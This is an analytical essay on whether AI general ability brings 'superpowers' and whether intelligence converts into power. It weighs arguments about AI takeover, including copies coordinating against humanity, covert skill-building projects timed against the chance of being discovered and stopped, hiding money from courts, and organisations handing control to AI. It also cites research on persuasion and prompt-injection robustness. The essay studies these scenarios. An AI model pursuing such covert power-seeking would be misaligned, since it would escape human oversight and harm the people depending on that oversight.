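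AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, but this general factor doesn't show that intelligence improves every skill. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores today. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise a single ability, while in the "contingent" world, they work on each ability separately. The two worlds do lead to different predictions about other things.

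| | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that no developer works on | Improves along with everything else | Stays poor |
| A test unlike anything in a model's training | Ranks models much as other tests do | Ranks them unpredictably |
| Specialised training data | Helps with unrelated skills too | Helps mainly with the skill it covers |
| The cost of broad progress | One line of work lifts everything | Developers pay for every improvement in every skill |

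In AI, training on one task has sometimes produced other skills and sometimes not. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. A few years later, language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven record in coding and mathematics as weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills. Claude's drop on Vending-Bench also supports the contingent world if losing some business training caused the drop. However, Claude models got better at controlling robots without special training in robotics.

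Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of famous odd tests would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

### Alexander's defence of a single concept

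In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, lifting weights and nearly everything else that takes muscle. It is unclear whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win a fight and the other lift more. Both concepts are still useful because the abilities they cover tend to go together. Grip strength in the left and right hands correlates at 0.76, and verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72.

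Alexander thinks the same approach has worked for AI. Researchers spent years trying to build in an expert understanding of language or vision, then found that a bigger network with more data did better. He expects a big enough network to outdo people in many ways, though perhaps not all. He also argues that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea even if intelligence is only a bundle of correlated abilities. In his analogy, steroids are locked in a box with a tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it could become stronger still.

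*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical "football quotient" that combines a written test and a physical one. GPT-4 would probably do very well on the written test but couldn't take the physical one, while a trained monkey might do the opposite. GPT-4 also had no long-term memory, so it might pass a bar exam but couldn't represent a client over several meetings. Like Lewis, the reply attributes the general factor in people to their shared design. AI systems can lack vision, memory or movement altogether, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

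One commenter answered that computing power might be AI's general factor, and that models trained on images as well as text would soon do much better on the football test. Models have since gained vision and better control of robots, which supports this view. But most still don't update their weights as they work, so the objection about memory has lasted longer.

Alexander's argument also shows less about superpowers by his own numbers, because a superpower is an extreme ability. If two abilities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.72, someone who is 4 standard deviations above average on one will on average be 2.9 above on the other. About one person in 30,000 is that good at the first skill, and about one in 500 is that good at the second. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test when he was the best chess player in the world, which puts him in the top 1% but a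 long way from the top. Even with a strong general factor, a system that was superhuman at hacking could be merely good at something else.

### Realists and pluralists

Researchers often disagree about such evidence because they start from different ideas of intelligence, according to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025). Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists reject all three claims and think intelligence consists of many processes, each of which makes sense only in the environment where it developed.

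The realist view appears in a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which gives an agent π a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^{\pi}$$

*V* is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and *w* is the weight given to that environment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at coding and 0.1 at handling objects, and another scores 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first scores higher overall, 0.50 to 0.45. If handling objects gets 70% of the weight, the second scores higher, 0.47 to 0.34. A realist has to explain why one set of weights is right.

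Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in what direction. The method suits a desert with no landmarks and would work badly in a forest. Realists reply that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a path, but in different ways. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees these as the same problem.

Realists see steady improvement across many benchmarks as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see it as improvement on those particular benchmarks. When a robot fails to close a rubbish bag, realists see an engineering problem that more data or a bigger model will fix, while pluralists see a basic mismatch between the system and the task.

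Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies, and calling a species intelligent explains very little. We can assess the additions to Bostrom's list without settling this debate. We only need to know which skills improve together in the systems that companies build, which researchers can measure.

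### Persuasion and model size

Persuasion is already part of Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, but it is a good test case because large experiments have measured how it changes with model size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages about American politics and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and extra size adds little persuasiveness once a model does both.

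Persuasion through conversation left more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, models moved people's opinions a further 1.59 points on a 100-point scale. But among models that companies had refined by their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 points, and the true gain could easily have been zero.

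Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. At 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be considerably larger. This doesn't quite show that persuasion is separate from general ability, since refinement after the initial training can make a model better at many things.

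In a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters prepared for an average of eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a test with real money, an AI increased donations to Save the Children, and the increase was more than three times as large as the one achieved by canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

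The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and message length. Before that, it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. Under the limits, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

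Matching elite debaters at their own pace is still impressive, and commercial models did it with a prompt telling them to provide information. General progress therefore made models superhuman at persuasion in text chats without anyone training them for it. But their advantage over the debaters came from writing more, which would matter less with a minister who reads one page a day.

### Robustness and creativity

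Resistance to attack seems to depend much less on general ability, though there was some reason to expect otherwise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety tests tracked capability closely. Two tests of how well models satisfy people's preferences correlated with it at 0.79 and 0.62, about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. The researchers also found it hard to guess in advance which tests would track capability, so a critic's feeling that a skill is separate from intelligence is weak evidence that it is.

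Later competitions in which the public attacked AI agents gave different results on robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also found only a weak link, which could be due to chance, and large differences between model families of similar capability. How a company trains its models may therefore matter more for robustness than how capable they are. This fits both the contingent world and the superhuman Go programs that lose to weak attackers.

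Creativity falls between persuasion and robustness in how closely it follows general intelligence. It isn't one of the proposed additions, but both strategy and invention need it. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scored 83 models on 67 tests in six areas, from storytelling to science, and found that one creativity factor described the scores well. Models' overall creativity scores had rank correlations of 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.62 with a test of general knowledge. Squaring these correlations shows that reasoning rank accounts for about 30% of the variation in creativity rank, and knowledge rank for about 38%.

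Among models of disclosed size, larger ones were more creative, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation fell to 0.37 when the researchers measured size by only the part of each network that is active at one time. Telling models to be creative raised their scores about four times as much as switching on their reasoning mode did, although the two comparisons used different models, so a skill that seems to be missing may just be unused. But the best person still beat the best model on the five tasks that both took, and clever text is limited evidence that a system could invent something that works.

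These differences may come from what ordinary training contains. Persuasion in text draws on knowledge and fluent writing, which language models learn anyway. Resisting attacks requires handling inputs chosen to cause trouble, which are rare in ordinary text. If this is right, general progress should improve the skills that resemble a model's training much more than the others.

### What indirect reach needs

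A system that didn't get a skill directly could still try to build it. In a deep world, it could do this by raising its general ability. In a contingent world, it would need a separate project for each skill. Its copies could run many projects at once, but each project would need its own data, experiments and equipment.

Forecasters tend to neglect how hard such projects are. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho examine the claim that technologies such as molecular nanotechnology would arrive within a few years of AI automating AI research. They think it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly at that point, but they doubt that a lack of excellent workers is the main thing holding technology back.

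They propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating assumptions about the AI systems, including their number, speed and physical equipment, and then estimating how long the systems would take to develop it. The only public example they know of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it in a matter of weeks. His analysis starts after the robots exist, so it leaves open how long an AI system without robots would take to get them.

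Denain and Ho argue that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent, we can reason about a weaker case. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level systems couldn't, we would at least know which extra ability a superintelligence would need to build it. The same method could work for a missing skill.

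Building a skill usually takes feedback on whether each attempt worked. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with people to train a model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its predictions to choose replies made open models about 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive. At nine minutes each, the conversations would take almost a year if held one after another, but 1,000 people talking at once could finish them in less than nine hours.

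It takes much longer to learn how to change minds for good. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system learning which arguments last would have to wait months for each round of results, however many people it talked to.

Today's systems also make little use of feedback they gather themselves. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly, and there was little evidence that they learned from experience. Newer models may do better, but until systems can improve by practising, they will have to build skills through separate training, which usually takes far more examples.

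The equipment an AI can use depends on what other people allow. An AI doing research inside a company may have thousands of processors, which is enough to work on memory or computer security. The same system couldn't test a robot hand without access to a workshop. It could hire people to run the tests, but it would have to pay them and wait for the results.

### How delay changes the outcome

The time a project takes can be split roughly into thinking and waiting:

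$$T = \frac{W}{s} + n\,e$$

Faster thinking shortens the time spent thinking on a project, but not the time taken by experiments that have to follow one another. Suppose a project would take people ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent on 48 month-long experiments done in sequence. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish in just over four years. Thinking a million times faster would save only about three more weeks.

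Greater intelligence helps more if it reduces the number of experiments. A system that learned as much from 12 experiments as people do from 48 would finish in about 13 months. Accurate simulations could also reduce the number, though a simulation of a computer network is more likely to be accurate than one of a government.

Opponents could respond during that time. If they had a 3% chance each month of discovering and stopping the project, the system would have about a 68% chance of finishing the 13-month version and about 23% of finishing the four-year version. The monthly risk depends on the project. Experiments on a company's own processors look like ordinary work, while a robot factory needs land, suppliers and permits. At a 10% monthly risk, even the 13-month version would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

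These figures are based on the assumption that people want to stop the project. People may instead be paying for it, since companies are already trying to give AI systems better memory, greater reliability and robot bodies. A system could wait for its developers to fill these gaps. Developers would be less likely to help it with skills that no customer wants, such as keeping its money out of reach of a court.

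### Which additions would follow?

| Proposed addition | Effect of greater general ability | Prospects of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over long tasks | Strong so far, at least in software | Good where a computer can check the work |
| Situational awareness | Strong for facts about itself, weaker against a realistic test | Limited by the evidence that testers control |
| Continual learning | Partial, through better use of notes | Good, since most of the research needs only computers |
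| Sensing | Small | Quick if it can break into existing cameras, slow if it must install its own |
| Physical skill | Modest, and mostly in planning movements | Slow, because it needs data, robots and factories |
| Resistance to exploitation | Weak | Possible with enough computing power, but hard to confirm |
| Autonomy | The skill grows with reliability | Permission depends on other people |
| Resources | Earning improves, though unevenly | Legal ownership depends on other people |
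| Human allies | Persuasion improves | Trust depends on other people |

Reliability is the skill most likely to come directly with greater general ability. The length of software tasks that models can finish has grown quickly as the models have improved in general, although gains in ordinary workplaces have been smaller. Situational awareness is nearly as likely to come with general ability, and newer models have generally been better at telling tests from real use.

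Continual learning is the best candidate for a missing skill that a more intelligent system could gain indirectly, through research. Researchers can study methods for updating weights without forgetting on the same processors that train the models, and the system's own progress would provide some of the feedback. The methods would still have to be tested on real jobs, which would take time. Once a system could learn from experience, it could pick up other skills more easily, including those that depend on knowing particular people.

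Physical skill could come by either route, but later. Better reasoning already helps models program and steer robots, but building enough robots to replace human workers would take longer, and people would notice. Resistance to exploitation is less predictable, because a system that attacked copies of itself to find its weaknesses couldn't know it had found them all.

Greater intelligence can make a system better at asking for permission, property and trust, but people decide whether and when to give them. Research could help with trust, for example by giving an official a way to read an AI's intentions from its weights. The official would still need a good reason, other than the AI's word, to believe the method works.

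## Do arguments about AI takeover overrate intelligence?

Several critics think arguments about AI takeover go wrong before anyone lists an AI's superpowers, because they assume that power comes mostly from skill. In their view, an AI that could out-think everyone alive would normally still have little power, because people would decide whether it got permission, property and trust.

### The cleverest people don't run the world

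Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

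If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the people with the most of it, such as physicists, don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power is more closely related to height than to this kind of intelligence. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives him authority. Companies are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, but Patel thinks this training has little to do with power. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

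Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, says in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ (100). She adds that elected representatives seem to be only slightly smarter than other people, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

Her income figures range from $200 to about $620 a year for each IQ point, a useful but hardly overwhelming gain. Such estimates depend on what researchers hold constant. Comparing only people with the same education, for example, leaves out whatever intelligence adds by helping people get that education. Income is also a poor measure of power, since many surgeons earn more than the ministers who set their hospitals' budgets.

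The lack of physicists in high office is only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help people gain power. Suppose that power and intelligence each follow a bell curve among the 260 million or so American adults, with a correlation of 0.4. We would expect the most powerful adult to be about 5.8 standard deviations above average in power but only about 2.3 above average in intelligence. More than two million adults would be more intelligent. So even if intelligence helps, we should expect most presidents not to be geniuses.

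### Why comparisons among people can't settle it

A correlation describes the differences that exist in a particular group. If power rises in a straight line with intelligence, the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where *b* is how much power each extra unit of intelligence brings, σₓ is how widely the group varies in intelligence, and σₑ is how widely it varies in everything else that brings power, such as luck, family and connections.

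If *b* is 1 and σₑ is 3, the correlation is only 0.32 in a group whose intelligence has a spread of 1, but 0.96 in a group with a spread of 10, although each unit of intelligence adds the same amount of power in both. If people are all fairly similar and AI systems could be far more intelligent, a weak correlation among people is compatible with an enormous advantage for the AI. The LessWrong post *against intelligence* claims that power has little to do with intelligence. One reader similarly replied that even if this were true of people, it needn't be true of a superintelligence outside the human range.

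This reply doesn't show that the advantage would be enormous, because the relationship between intelligence and power might not stay linear beyond the human range. Each further gain in intelligence could add less power than the last, or suddenly much more. We can't tell which from data on humans, just as we couldn't tell that water boils from measurements between 10°C and 90°C.

Grace questions whether the range of human ability is so narrow. Her example is chess, where a player with an Elo rating 200 points above an opponent's can expect to score about 75%. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart, and she estimates that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, so they took about 40 years to cross most of the human range.

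She says her ratings for random play come from guesses on a chess forum. They also describe levels of skill below the best human's, while the dispute is about the levels above. Chess programs have kept improving since 1997 and are now far stronger than any person, but other tasks may have less room for improvement.

### Brains and culture

The usual evidence that intelligence brings power is that people dominate the planet and chimpanzees don't. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans this advantage. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, answers that a much larger increase had already happened before humans appeared, without producing such an advantage. So we can't assume that the next increase in intelligence will bring a matching increase in power.

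David Chapman, a former AI researcher, credits human power to accumulated culture rather than innate intelligence. He points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people significant power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution, and a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the Industrial Revolution.

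Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of a great many other people, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Grace concludes that an AI would gain almost nothing just from matching one human mind.

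This is a good reason not to credit human success to individual brains, but it is less reassuring about AI. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it starts with much of what Bob inherited. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using human knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

She has two remaining doubts. First, an AI can't learn everything that people learn by reading, because people also learn by copying habits and by using things that others designed. A factory owner, for example, can use machines without being able to explain them all. Second, society may deny an AI things it allows people, such as jobs and legal rights.

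Culture also needed brains that could absorb it. Chimpanzees raised by people don't learn engineering, so human intelligence may have been necessary for our power, even though that power took a very long time to develop. An AI might not have to wait so long, because the knowledge already exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, defends Bostrom's argument against Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply says that Bostrom never claimed that more intelligence always brings a matching gain in power, and that an AI wouldn't need to be omnipotent to have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees. It also argues that animals are a poor guide to AI, because engineers could build minds that evolution would have had great difficulty producing.

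### One mind or a society

Patel thinks intelligence mainly benefits groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, or benefits to other people. He thinks people in smarter societies save more and cooperate better, so they can manage projects as complicated as a space shuttle. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

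The contrast between the two correlations isn't good evidence of spillovers by itself. Averaging over millions of people cancels out most of their personal luck, so σₑ in the formula above gets smaller. Suppose national averages have a spread of 0.5 and the other differences between nations a spread of 0.3. The correlation is then 0.86 instead of 0.32, with *b* still equal to 1. To show spillovers, researchers would have to find that *b* is larger for nations, meaning that one extra point of average IQ goes with a bigger difference in income than one extra point does for an individual.

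Rich countries also have better schools and nutrition, which probably raise test scores, so wealth could be a cause of high scores rather than a result. Critics of national IQ figures add that many poor countries' figures come from small or unrepresentative samples.

If Patel is right about societies, AI may be more dangerous, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model. A reader replying to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could then cooperate. Patel expects something like this in business, where he thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means.

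Groups of people already do things that no individual could. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl thinks governments, religions and companies already display superintelligence. One of his examples is Japan's Kaizen system, in which managers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that the workers could improve their own part of it.

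Grace uses companies to test the argument for AI risk. Companies pursue goals that don't match humanity's, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power. If these traits were enough for a takeover, companies should already have taken over, but people mostly keep them under control. One could reply that companies consist of people, who can object or quit, and that companies aren't much smarter than people or very consistent in what they want. Grace answers that these differences between companies and AI would then be decisive, so people who make the argument about AI should state them explicitly.

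She also warns against confusing what one person can do with what a society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to do better than the whole project. She allows an exception for problems where only the best solver counts. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first machine to solve one surpasses all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

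Karnofsky's argument from numbers avoids her objection because it doesn't depend on one exceptional mind. In his Cold Takes post, he assumes that around 2036, someone will build the first AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Using estimates based on Cotra's work, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and their numbers could soon reach billions.

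In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. A population of 300 million would be ten thousand times as large.

Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI copies coordinated against humanity, and sets aside whether they would. Grace points out that the danger depends on how much of their work serves the AI's own goals. Most of it would probably go to tasks set by their owners, who would keep the proceeds. But even 1% of 300 million copies would be three million full-time workers, more than the entire American military.

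Identical models make the same mistakes, and an attack that works on one probably works on the rest, so a population of copies has weaknesses that a nation doesn't. But the copies would find it easier to agree. If power comes from getting large numbers to work together, as Patel argues, a system that could do this with its copies would need much less trust from people.

### Speed and room for improvement

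Davis doesn't think faster thinking is a source of power in itself. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do everything B can, given ten times as long. MIRI accepts this but argues that saving time is what makes speed dangerous. It cites Bostrom's estimate that a mind could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an AI could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

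MIRI also imagines that a person who travelled back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant. But the traveller brings tools as well as ideas, so the example doesn't show what thinking alone could do.

Bostrom's estimate also concerns what physics allows, and isn't a forecast of how fast AI systems will be. Today's agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. MIRI acknowledges that if a scientific breakthrough required building a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit an AI more than its thinking speed. People could then monitor and regulate the AI's progress more easily.

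Grace questions whether greater intelligence should beat other advantages over time. If an AI started with a thousandth of everyone else's resources, and its resources grew at 10% a year while theirs grew at 3%, it would take about 105 years to catch up. If its resources doubled every year, it would take just over ten. How much a lead in intelligence matters therefore depends heavily on the growth it can produce, which we can't learn by comparing how clever the two sides are.

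Some tasks also leave little room to do better than people. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we can, because small errors in the measurements grow too quickly. Grace thinks a lot of tasks have plenty of room above the human level, but says this isn't obvious. She expects more room in contests, where a slight edge can be enough to win.

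Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think there is much less room than people assume. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about their work, gives three kinds of limit on human ability:

- Computational limits, as in chess, where people can't calculate enough moves.
- Intrinsic limits, as in writing.
- Knowledge limits, as in medical research, where people don't yet have the facts.

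Raw computing power helps most when computation limits performance, as in chess, and one argument is that most tasks aren't like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to forecast elections, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood what they meant by human ability. They mean what trained people can do with all their tools, which can include AI, rather than what a brain can do on its own, so better AI improves human ability too. They think a well-trained team with fairly simple software can already get nearly everything out of the available data.

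Later evidence on persuasion is less favorable to them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than both elite debaters and professional canvassers. But giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, and the debaters had no AI of their own, whereas the prediction is about people with AI tools.

### Other people get in the way

*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis, argues that stories of AI takeover treat human weakness as if it only helped the AI. People in these stories are easy to bribe, frighten and fool, but they don't let the AI down, lie to it or wreck its plan by doing something foolish. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the many things that get in the way of a plan.

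Elkus's main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. Putin depended on informants, spies and officers who told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight. A mastermind who can't see events for himself is unlikely to know when his agents are misleading him. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who together tricked the companies' software into raising fares. An AI that tried to manage people could expect them to deceive it too, perhaps with the help of AI tools.

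He applies the same reasoning to the Covid-19 pandemic. Public health bodies had enormous numbers of people and computers, but they failed to get many Americans to wear masks. Besides designing the best policy, a planner has to predict how millions of people will react to it, and history suggests that policymakers are bad at this.

Friction makes a quick and precise takeover less likely, especially one that depends on long chains of people. But it affects everybody, including the governments that would have to stop an AI. Conquerors and dictators have succeeded despite it, and Putin remained in power after his plan failed. An AI might also avoid some of Putin's problems, because its copies could read messages and records directly instead of relying on frightened subordinates, although the copies might all misread the same material in the same way. Elkus says his objections don't decisively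 refute the takeover stories.

Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a clever enough system could get the other sources of power for itself, since they expect it to pay, trick or persuade people to act for it. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks, but they deny that these bottlenecks will happen to fall near the human level.

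This is a reasonable point, but even if an AI could become far more intelligent than people, its ability to get them to do things might level off earlier. A better argument may persuade someone who is listening, but it won't persuade an official who has orders not to talk to the system.

### Power that people hand over

An AI might not need to trick anyone if people choose to put it in charge. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives one author's view, not the organisation's, argues that we should expect people to do this. The most capable system at any time is the one companies most want to connect to everything, so a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

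Competition pushes companies to act on AI recommendations without checking them. Two investment firms might have equally good AI systems that reliably outperform human traders. If one has a team check every recommendation before acting on it and the other follows its AI blindly, the second can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and so earn much more. The same pressure would apply wherever checking takes longer than deciding.

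It is also hard to stop using a system once people depend on it. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, switching it off will mean 100 more deaths a week, even though everyone recently thought saving 100 was normal. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. Davis thinks people could easily build robots with an off switch that the machine can't block. MIRI's author replies that no such switch exists for today's advanced AI systems, and that the real obstacle would be getting people to agree to use it.

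David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who has worked at Anthropic, expects a slower loss of control. In an interview with Wiblin, he argues that democracy spread because of competition between countries, not because people became more enlightened. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power did better than others. If AI could do all the work that people do, governments would have much less reason to keep sharing power with citizens.

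This argument largely accepts Patel's view of power. He says people usually gain power by being trusted to do useful work, and the AI in this argument gains authority the same way. If he is right, we should worry less about an AI that gains power by scheming and more about one that gains it by doing its job well. Whether the AI then used that power against people would depend on its goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that handing over power will be slow enough for people to control, because AI's benefits and risks come from using it, not from developing it, and companies, governments and individuals can intervene at many points between the two. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous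 costs of not modernising it.

Some people will probably hand over power much faster than others. An airport authority may take decades, but an AI company can change how it works within months. By its own rating, Anthropic gave Claude a much larger role in its research within six months, and AI research is the activity that matters most to Bostrom's argument.

Companies can also take power back from AI models. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in, even though this had some downsides for the company. But the main model involved was internal, and no hospital depended on it.

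### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is only about what "intelligence" means. MIRI uses the word for whatever power doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or the details of its surroundings. Jaegle and a co-author (2022) argue that agents have little power of this kind, because their performance generally doesn't carry over to a new context. They treat intelligence as a property of an agent together with its environment, tools and culture. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

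We can avoid this dispute by naming particular abilities. MIRI quotes a version of the intelligence explosion argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that relies only on programming ability and various reasoning abilities. If systems that are better at programming can create systems that are better still, and the reasoning abilities improve along with programming, all these abilities should rise rapidly unless something gets in the way.

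Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question is about power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Bostrom could agree, since he chose his six superpowers for their use in gaining control. They disagree about how far an AI's own abilities determine its power, and that depends on the answers to three questions about the world.

| Question | Evidence for the critics | Evidence for those who expect AI to gain power |
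|---|---|---|
| Do copies act as one? | Copies that work for different owners serve those owners | Copies cooperate across owners towards a shared goal |
| Does faster thinking speed everything up? | Experiments, construction and permits still set the pace when thinking is cheap | Whole fields move many times faster once AI does the thinking |
| Do institutions notice and resist? | Organisations take authority away from a system they depend on, and don't soon give it back | Organisations fail to notice a problem, or notice it and carry on because stopping costs too much |

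The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that copies can act together, but nearly all the agents ran on the same model inside one company. Nobody has yet seen copies working for two rival companies turn against both companies.

The third question matters most if AI gains power by being useful, because a system that people could easily stop using would have little power. It is also the question we know least about, since most organisations haven't depended on AI long enough to face a choice between safety and a system they can't do without. OpenAI took eight days to notice the July break-in, even though the agents, as far as investigators could tell, weren't trying to fool people.
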